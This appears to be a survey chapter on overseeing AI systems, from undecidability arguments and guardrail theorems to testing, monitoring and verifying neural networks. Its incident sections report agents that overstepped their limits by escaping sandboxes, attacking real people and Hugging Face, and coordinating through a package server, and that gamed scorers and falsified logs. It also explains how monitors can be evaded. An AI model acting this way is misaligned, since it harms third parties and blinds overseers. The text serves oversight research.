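The program always reads position 9. But a checker that records only a range for each value has 0 to 9 for both x and y, so it calculates that x + y could be as large as 18 and rejects the program. The programmer can usually get it accepted by adding a line that stops the program if x + y is greater than 9. That line never has any effect when the program runs, but it lets the checker rule out sums above 9.

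Accepting an unsafe program is worse than rejecting a safe one, because it can give an attacker control of the kernel rather than just waste a programmer's time. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul showed at a hacking contest that the eBPF verifier miscalculated the ranges of some 32-bit values, so it could accept a program that read and wrote kernel memory outside the permitted area. Researchers have found other errors of this kind, and the verifier also needed changes after the discovery of Spectre. Many Linux distributions now allow only administrators to load eBPF programs by default.

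The verifier is supposed to be a sound check, but it is a large program that changes often, so Anderson's third requirement is hard to meet. In 2023 researchers at Rutgers University used an automatic solver to check 16 versions of one part of it, the code that calculates ranges. They found previously unknown bugs in older versions and proved that the calculations in the most recent version they checked were sound.

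## Arguments from undecidability against overseeing advanced AI

The eBPF verifier can't predict what every program will do, so it rejects the ones it can't clear. Some researchers argue from the halting problem that nobody could safely oversee a sufficiently advanced AI. The best-known version of the argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. It concerns *superintelligence*, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human, and it has four steps:

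1. A superintelligent AI can run any program.
2. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether running it will harm people.
3. Therefore no overseer can always tell whether the AI will harm people.
4. Therefore nobody can safely contain the AI.

Step 2 is a theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues prove it with a version of the earlier program `suspect` that takes a program as input, simulates it, and harms people if that program stops. The other three steps are open to dispute.

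### What it means to run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. Simulating any Turing machine takes no special intelligence, and a web browser can do it, given enough memory, because a web page can contain any program. But the browser doesn't let that program read the user's files without permission, so a system that can run any program may still be very limited in what it can do with the results.

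*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers need to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

This objection needs a qualification, because the program in the proof is a particular program. It runs another program supplied in its input, so no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether it will do harm. The same would be true of an AI that ran any program a user supplied until that program finished, and then did something harmful.

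CSER's better reply is that engineers can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any algorithm, but people have reasons for choosing what to work out. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

AI agents now write and run their own code, which makes the assumption more realistic than it was in 2021. But the proof doesn't apply if developers limit an agent's total running time, because a checker could then run the agent in isolation with the same inputs for that long.

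### From prediction to containment

Even if an AI meets the assumption, the theorem shows only that no overseer can be right about every run. An overseer may still be right about nearly all of them. People can also often prove what a program will do without running it. For example, we can prove that binary search stops on every array without running it on any of them. Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore wrong when they write that any method of predicting harm has to simulate the AI.

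They also argue from Rice's theorem that people may be unable to tell when superintelligence has arrived. But the theorem also applies to whether a program sorts lists correctly, and programmers have proved that many particular programs do. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a similarly unwarranted conclusion from Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave undecidably. A question can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases, and each case still has a yes-or-no answer.

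The last step depends on an unusual definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and *allows it to act otherwise*. By this definition, overseers who prevented all harm but sometimes stopped the AI unnecessarily would have failed to contain it, though most people would say they had contained it with some false alarms.

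The control strategy in the theorem also has to approve or reject a whole run before it starts. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites the theorem as showing that nobody can always decide "at runtime" whether an action will cause harm, but the theorem doesn't cover decisions made during a run. In the proof, harm is a single named operation, so a monitor that sees every action can block it without error.

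The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues say that overseers will, at best, have to accept an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. Those errors could all be false alarms. The paper also points out that people already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and that computability theory can't settle whether similar confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

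People who argue from undecidability against overseeing advanced AI have a serious reason to doubt that developers will restrict an AI enough to verify it. People want advanced AI to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and a system that handles only a narrow range of programs and inputs may be little help with these problems.

### Guards on what a model writes

Developers of language models commonly add *guardrails*, such as lists of banned phrases or a second model that checks whether an answer is acceptable. Amer and colleagues determine when a guardrail can be perfect. Their *guard* is an algorithm that takes the prompt and the output and either blocks or passes the output. Like an exact monitor, an exact guard has no misses and no false alarms.

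For a model that can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm can itself serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether the policy forbids a given string by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and seeing what the guard does with that prompt. The search always succeeds because the model can produce every string.

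If no algorithm can correctly sort all outputs into permitted and forbidden, every guard is wrong about infinitely many of them. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, someone could correct it by adding a list of the exceptions, and the corrected guard would be such an algorithm. So a guard that never allows a forbidden output must block infinitely many permitted ones.

| What the policy forbids | Can an exact guard exist? |
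|---|---|
| Phrases on a fixed list | Yes |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within their first 1,000 steps | Yes |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |
| False statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No |
| Messages that lead a perfectly obedient reader to do harm | No |

The reader in the last row follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues say the result is therefore not a theorem about persuading real people.

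The main theorem doesn't apply to real models, because they stop at some maximum length and so have only finitely many possible outputs. A table listing the forbidden outputs is an exact guard. However, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right table for every maximum length, so an exact guard can exist without anyone knowing how to build it.

The theorem also doesn't set a minimum for the average error. Suppose a model produces each output with some fixed probability. Even if infinitely many outputs are possible, some finite set of them accounts for more than 99.9% of what the model writes. A guard could pass the permitted outputs in that set and block everything else. It would never miss a forbidden output and would raise a false alarm less than 0.1% of the time. Someone would still have to find out which outputs in the set are permitted, and no single algorithm can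 do that for every set.

### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims to have found a limit that applies even to single decisions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a string of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity because the program would have to contain most of the information in the digits.

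Hasan encodes one decision by an AI as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy. The theorem says that, for any sound set of axioms and any sufficiently large n, no x has a proof of this statement:

x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n.

To see why, suppose that such proofs exist for arbitrarily large n. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it finds one for a statement of this form, and print the x in it. The program has to contain the axioms and n, but writing n takes only about log n digits, so for large n the program is shorter than n. Since it prints x, K(x) is less than n, which contradicts the proven statement.

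Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision above a given complexity. This doesn't follow. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a fixed verifier can't prove that a decision is above that complexity, but it doesn't have to prove this to certify that the decision is compliant. Suppose the policy says that a car must not go faster than 50 km/h, and the input is a camera image with millions of irregular pixels. The input is very complex, but the verifier only has to check the speed that the AI chose.

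Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision, much like proof-carrying code. This is sensible, but it couldn't overcome the claimed limit if the limit were real. Hasan counts a decision as certifiable exactly when a proof of its compliance exists, so a decision that no verifier could certify would have no proof to attach.

### Systems that always stop

If the problem comes from programs that may run forever, engineers could build AI systems that always stop, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that someone has written a *judge*, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. No algorithm can determine, for every AI, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge, so they want developers to build AI from parts with proven properties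 rather than try to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always finishes. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to each output. But a prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has more than 10^240 possible values. It takes less computation to apply the judge to each output as the network produces it, and if every rejected output is replaced with one the judge accepts, the combined system always satisfies the judge.

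Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model writes its answer piece by piece until it produces a marker for the end of the text. The marker might never come, so developers also set a maximum length. But an *agent* calls the model again and again, and the outer loop may have no such limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter for the whole system, or a goal that makes continued running less and less attractive:

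U = R − αe^(βt)

Here R is the reward for what the system has achieved, t is the time it has been running, and α and β are positive constants. If R has an upper limit, the penalty eventually exceeds it.

The counter guarantees that the system stops, provided that the system can't change the counter. The penalty is less reliable because it works only if the AI pursues the goal its designers gave it, and Melo and colleagues set out to solve the problem that an AI may not pursue that goal. Even a system that is guaranteed to stop can be unsafe, because it can do harm in its first second.

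Melo and colleagues go too far in saying that if a program is guaranteed to stop, its other properties are decidable as well. As we saw earlier, no general method can determine whether a program always returns 0, even among programs that finish on every input. The number of possible inputs must also be finite. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, that being able to check a system doesn't make it aligned, and that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty.

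### Finite systems that are too large to check

Every real computer has limited memory, so in principle an algorithm can answer any question about what the computer will do on inputs of limited length. This is a correct objection to any argument that relies on undecidability alone, but it gives overseers little practical help. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping systems to about 2^80 states rather than 2^1,000,000. Even with 2^80 states, a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 38 million years to check them all.

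Proponents of these arguments add that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. But the earlier bounds for programs with limited memory show that the checking computer needs only a little more memory than the one it checks, and the main obstacle is the time the check takes.

Großmann also collects some results on how hard it is to check AI systems in particular. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. For one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory that any method needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Großmann notes that these results concern worst cases and don't show that every system is hard to check.

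*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that examine prompts before they reach an untrusted language model. The filter must run much faster than the model, and its designers can try prompts on the model but can't look inside it. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for some models no such filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If such a filter passes 99% of the harmless prompts, it also passes about 99% of the harmful ones.

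This result is stronger than the theorem about exact guards because it applies to filters and models that run for a limited time, and it rules out even a moderately good filter. Ball and colleagues prove a related result for filters that examine outputs, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They also find barriers for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

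However, the theorem shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one. The result for outputs also relies on a measure of harm that they choose to suit the proof and that the filter has no access to. Their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe is therefore right only if it means that filters can't make every model safe.

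Proponents of these arguments point out that cryptographers have often dismissed a weakness as artificial and later seen someone exploit it. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw of this kind. This is a good reason not to rely on filters alone, particularly if a model's developer might be hostile, but it doesn't show how often filters fail on the models people use today.

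The theorem about prompts doesn't cover a filter that runs for as long as the model or uses information from inside it. In reply, Ball and colleagues ask who would check a filter as powerful as the model, and why anyone with a trustworthy system that powerful would still use the untrusted one.

### The cost of refusing

An overseer can avoid missing harmful behaviour by refusing anything it can't confirm is safe. The theorems about exact guards and containment don't rule this out, because they all require the overseer to also allow harmless behaviour. The eBPF verifier shows that this approach can work when programs are small and programmers are willing to rewrite rejected ones.

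With a general-purpose AI, refusal may do more harm. Amer and colleagues argue against assuming that blocking an output is harmless. A guard might withhold a warning, criticism that would have revealed a fault in the policy, or an unfamiliar idea that someone needs to find a cure or notice a vulnerability. Users can't easily object, since they never see what the guard removed.

Amer and colleagues present these harms as possibilities and don't claim that any real guard has caused them. They also accept that several outputs may meet the same need, so a guard that blocks one may still allow another. The harm probably depends on how unusual the request is. A summary of a letter suffers little if the model has to use familiar phrasing, but someone who asks for a new idea may not get one.

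### Adversaries and worst cases

Undecidability proofs rely on specially constructed cases, which may hardly ever occur in practice. Pérez-Acle's random programs rarely caused trouble for a test of reasonable length, but they weren't designed to pass it, as an attacker's program would be.

Melo and colleagues describe an AI that runs the verifier meant to check it and does the opposite of what the verdict predicts, much like the virus in Cohen's proof. Anyone who has the verifier's code can therefore easily construct the worst case, however rare it is among ordinary programs. A verifier that rejects everything it can't clear would reject this AI, and doing so would cause no harm. Refusal is therefore a defence here, with the drawback already described.

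Amer and colleagues show with a simple formula why a low average error may not be enough. Suppose that an adversary is behind a share α of all uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and then causes a loss of at least λ. If no use has a negative loss, the average loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ.

If one use in 100,000 is hostile, half of those attempts succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the average loss is at least $5 per use, even with a guard that makes almost no mistakes on ordinary outputs. The same calculation applies to decidable policies, so the danger comes from the guard's mistakes and the adversary's ability to find them, whether or not a perfect guard is possible. The adversary could be an AI that wanted to evade its overseers.

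### Capabilities that nobody foresaw

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has published several impossibility arguments about AI, separately argues that people can't reliably foresee some capabilities of advanced AI systems by monitoring the systems. Melo and colleagues list his work on monitorability among the undecidability results.

Undecidability supports the claim only in the sense that no method can foresee every capability of every possible system. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can foresee the next capabilities of a particular model. The search for an exception to Pólya's statement is a warning, because nothing in the first 900 million rounds indicated that it would find one. But that program followed a fixed rule that nobody could influence, whereas developers choose how to train a model and can test it at each stage.

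Even if Yampolskiy is right, a monitor may still detect a new capability once the system starts to use it. It can also block a named action whether or not anyone expected the system to attempt it. An unforeseen capability defeats this kind of blocking only if it lets the system act without being detected or change the monitor.

### Which conclusions survive

No method can vet every possible AI program without misses or false alarms. If there is no limit on what a model can write, no guard can perfectly enforce every rule about the truth or effects of its output. For some models, fast prompt filters are useless if the cryptographic assumption holds.

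The undecidability theorems don't rule out containing a particular AI, proving something about it or blocking specific actions. Under these theorems, overseers can still restrict the system, look inside it or accept false alarms, though each option has drawbacks.

Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule forbidding outputs because of their meaning or effect shouldn't simply require that the system never produce them. It should state what error rate is tolerable, in what kind of use and against what kind of adversary. No theorem can supply the error rate of a real guard, so someone has to measure it.

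## Testing and monitoring AI systems: what the evidence shows

People use the same methods to find out how often AI systems and ordinary software misbehave, but they learn less from them about AI systems, partly because of how developers make those systems. Developers train a language model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on a very large set of tasks. Nobody writes the rules that determine what the model does, so it has no line of rules that a programmer could read and correct, as one could with the fault in binary search.

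AI systems have no full specification. During training, an automatic check determines which results earn a reward, but the check only approximates what the developers want. OpenAI gives an example in a technical report of August 2026. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site, and the post had to show a particular time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent searched the machine, gave itself full control of it and changed the time directly. This met the condition and earned the reward, and rewarding such behaviour can make it more likely in later tasks.

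Even a clear rule can be hard to check. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, point out that traditional monitors rely on well-defined events, whereas a language model produces free text that needs interpreting. If a customer service agent must start with a warm greeting, the monitor has to recognise one. In their method, a language model labels the events and an ordinary program checks their order, much as the two-state monitor did. This catches more violations than asking a language model to judge the whole record, even when the labelling model is small, although a wrong label can still produce a wrong verdict.

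An AI system may also notice that someone is testing it and behave differently.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions a day. If it passes all thousand, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 in 1,000, which still allows for up to 3,000 failures in the next million prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today might get dangerous instructions once in a million attempts. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Two prompts can both get refusals and still have very different elicitation probabilities. The method has three steps:

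1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test set. If the bad output is one particular sentence, the model's own word probabilities give the answer directly. Otherwise, send the same prompt many times and count.
2. Take the ten highest values.
3. Fit a curve to them and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The curve is

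−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants that come from the ten values. Its form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

Suppose that the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the top prompt in 1,000 has one of 10^−6. The exponent has gone from 8 to 6, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75:

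| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A developer who had seen a thousand refusals would learn that one prompt in a million probably works about once in 340 attempts. Anyone who found such a prompt could keep sending it until it worked.

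Jones and colleagues tested forecasts from small samples using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then compared forecasts from a small sample with results from the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any one of 90,000 others would elicit the instructions, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, the figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed must have been very far off. Low forecasts give developers false confidence, and these forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

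Those tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts, and were right 75% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.14 where no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. The researchers also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not show how it acts when it has more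 freedom.

Like the rule of three, the method assumes that prompts in use come from the same source as prompts in the test. That assumption can fail, because attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them at the scale of real use would have cost too much. Someone also has to name the bad behaviour in advance, since nobody can measure the probability of something they haven't thought of.

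### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unexpected behaviour while testing how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. To see the most the agents could do, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

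Would a smaller test have revealed this? If every run had the same independent chance of 10 in 122, the chance that 20 runs would show nothing is

(112/122)^20 = 0.18, or 18%.

But the rate differed greatly between models. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance that 20 runs show none |
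|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 56% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | Unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 18% |

Twenty runs of Mythos 5 would almost certainly have revealed the problem, while twenty runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would more likely have missed it.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by one agent. In the extreme case, if a single Mythos 5 run had set off all the others, the chance of a run doing so would be about 1 in 43, and a test of 20 runs would miss this behavior about 62% of the time.

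None of these rates applies to ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable unless the agent went beyond the task. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because other agents also went beyond the task when they had everything they needed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that, with open internet access and no filters, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". But AISI, which has long experience of testing such models, says it didn't anticipate how far the agents would go.

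### When a system recognises a test

AISI can't say how far the agent in the worst case understood that its targets were real. Willison describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the agent searching the internet for words from the exercise and finding a project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. If the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it believed to be real, though a real maintainer still received the messages.

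Researchers more often worry about the opposite mistake, in which a model behaves well because it recognises a test. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

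If a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, only the tests it doesn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognises nine tests in ten, a record with no failures is therefore as weak as one from a test oracle that misses nine failures in ten.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests, so an investigator might find it in the code. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no mention of this in its output. This makes it hard to know how many test results show how the model behaves outside tests.

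A model is less likely to recognise a test that resembles real use, and no test resembles it completely. Developers therefore need to monitor a model after its release as well as test it beforehand, and AISI's experience suggests that they also need to monitor the tests.

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other. But they all had access to Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another, and later exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

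OpenAI has published a timeline, which shows how much its staff knew at each stage:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message on Artifactory, during training, asking other agents for a file | Nothing until about 26 May |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this date, a team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access |
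| 26 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | An alert the next day, which responders traced to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Overloaded Artifactory | An alert on 5 July; responders found the break-in, then repaired and rebuilt the server |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
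| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own systems | An alert the same day |

Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, two days after responders discovered the break-in at Artifactory. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the agents to that attack on 20 July, when staff investigating an alert from the previous day found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials among the agents' files. The alert concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what the agents had done to Hugging Face.

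Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failures to act are more instructive, because the alerts of 27 June and 5 July were correct, and responders even identified the improvised message board on 27 June. But on 6 July, the incident response leaders still didn't realise that the board existed or why it mattered. If a monitor can only report problems, someone with the authority to stop the run has to understand its reports.

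METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much OpenAI had missed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

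Testing one agent at a time couldn't have revealed this, because a lone agent would have had no other agent to write to. The result also shows a limit of forecasting from separate prompts, since whether an agent joined the attack depended heavily on what the others were doing.

The agents knew that an automatic scorer would mark their work, and this made their behaviour worse. Many had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, but OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to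 defeat.

How often agents behave like this also depends on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym could be more than a hundred times rarer when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. That is encouraging for customers, but OpenAI sells the product, and its experiments used the same set of tasks.

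### Reading a model's reasoning

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Korbak and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitors should read it. On a hard task, a model may need this text as working memory, so a plan to do something forbidden is likely to appear there before the model carries it out. The reasoning can also help distinguish between possible motives for the same action. For example, an agent that copies a file from Hugging Face might want the answers to its task or information about the scorer. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR had their reasoning and messages and could tell that they were usually more interested in the scorer.

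In AISI's worst case, the agent used one account to defend the malicious code and, a few minutes later, a second account to say it had checked the code and found nothing wrong. Someone who saw only the comments might have thought that two people agreed. A summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison reproduces, shows that the agent chose the delay to make the second comment seem independent.

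The best evidence that an agent's reasoning can reveal more than its actions comes from METR, which found that some agents falsified the record of what they did. They found a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined (about 7%) contain such falsifications. All the cases METR noticed were small trials, and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. In one case, the agent noted in its reasoning that the false output had appeared as planned.

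OpenAI says no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that the transcripts it received from OpenAI contained altered outputs. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, but neither organization explains the difference.

The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR isn't sure why, but suggests the cause may be OpenAI's policy of trying not to train models on the content of their reasoning, which would give them little practice at making it look good.

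Korbak and colleagues call this advantage fragile, because a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences it. If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behavior. Future models may also do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. A system can evade any monitor, whether of reasoning or of actions, if it learns what the monitor checks for.

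Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less in training and testing. It says the monitors it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the monitors raise. Hostile events are rare among millions of runs, so even a low false-alarm rate could make real alarms hard to find among the false ones, as happens in intrusion detection.

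An earlier alarm would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

### Reconstructing incidents from records

Monitoring did much more to explain these incidents than to prevent them. At AISI, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the security team noticed them on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. The team saw this through general network monitoring, which was not set up to watch the test. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then searched the records of all 122 runs, with software and by hand, and found the other cases.

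Tests and live monitors check for violations of rules that somebody has already thought of, whereas the records could be searched later for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. Before May 2026, few people would have written a rule against agents using a package server as a message board. Once OpenAI knew about it, it could search millions of old runs for similar behaviour. It found two trends that had been in the records long before anyone looked: agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, and they had become more likely to share information they weren't supposed to share.

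Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that auditing a log helps only if the auditors can work out what happened. A second reviewer may catch what the first missed, but doesn't help if neither understands the system. They also point out that some systems act too fast for a person to intervene, and that people who watch a model change a complex program often can't tell what the changes will do.

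METR's investigation shows how difficult an audit can be even with good access. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand very long transcripts, far too much to read themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, and they describe such AI assistants as often unreliable. One automatic search for falsified records missed the falsifications by the agent that had started the main message board. The transcripts also lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and METR can't rule out having missed more sophisticated falsifications.

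Even so, without the messages and transcripts, nobody could have established how many agents took part or why. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.

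## Proving properties of AI systems and of what surrounds them

Unlike a test or a log, a proof about an AI system would also cover future runs, whether or not the system detected that it was being monitored. Such a proof could be about the model itself, the code the model writes, or the software that confines it. Proofs about the model are the hardest of the three, and researchers have spent years on them.

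### A network with two units

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. This network has two units:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose that a and b are between 0 and 1, and that the specification requires y to be at most 1.5.

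The simplest approach is to track ranges, as in abstract interpretation. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification, because it allows for both units giving 1 at once, even though one of them always gives 0.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves it:

- If a ≥ b, the second unit gives 0, so y = a − b, which is at most 1.
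- If a < b, the first unit gives 0, so y = b − a, which is also at most 1.

A better bound works here without any splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line between its two end points. Adding the lines for the two units gives

(a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

Ranges lose the connection between the two units, but the lines keep it, so a and b cancel out.

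Lines don't always give a tight enough bound. If the second unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1) instead, the lines add up to a + 1/2, which can reach 1.5, although the true maximum is still 1. To prove that y is at most 1.2, a tool would have to split on one unit and then, in one of the two cases, on the other as well. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of units that are on and off, so a tool needs good bounds to avoid most of the splits.

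### What the verification tools can handle

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that splits on a unit only when necessary. They tried it on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system uses 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, so engineers can write exact specifications for it. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

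*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual competition that still uses these networks. The tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a network and a property. Three tools solved them all, proving the property in 139 cases and finding an input that violated it in the other 47. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017, and better bounds also contribute. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with bounds made of straight lines. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%.

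That score overstates how advanced the field is. A deliberately simple tool solved 46% of the same problems by searching for violations and then trying bounds without any splitting. The winner solved 38 of the 60 problems in the hardest new set.

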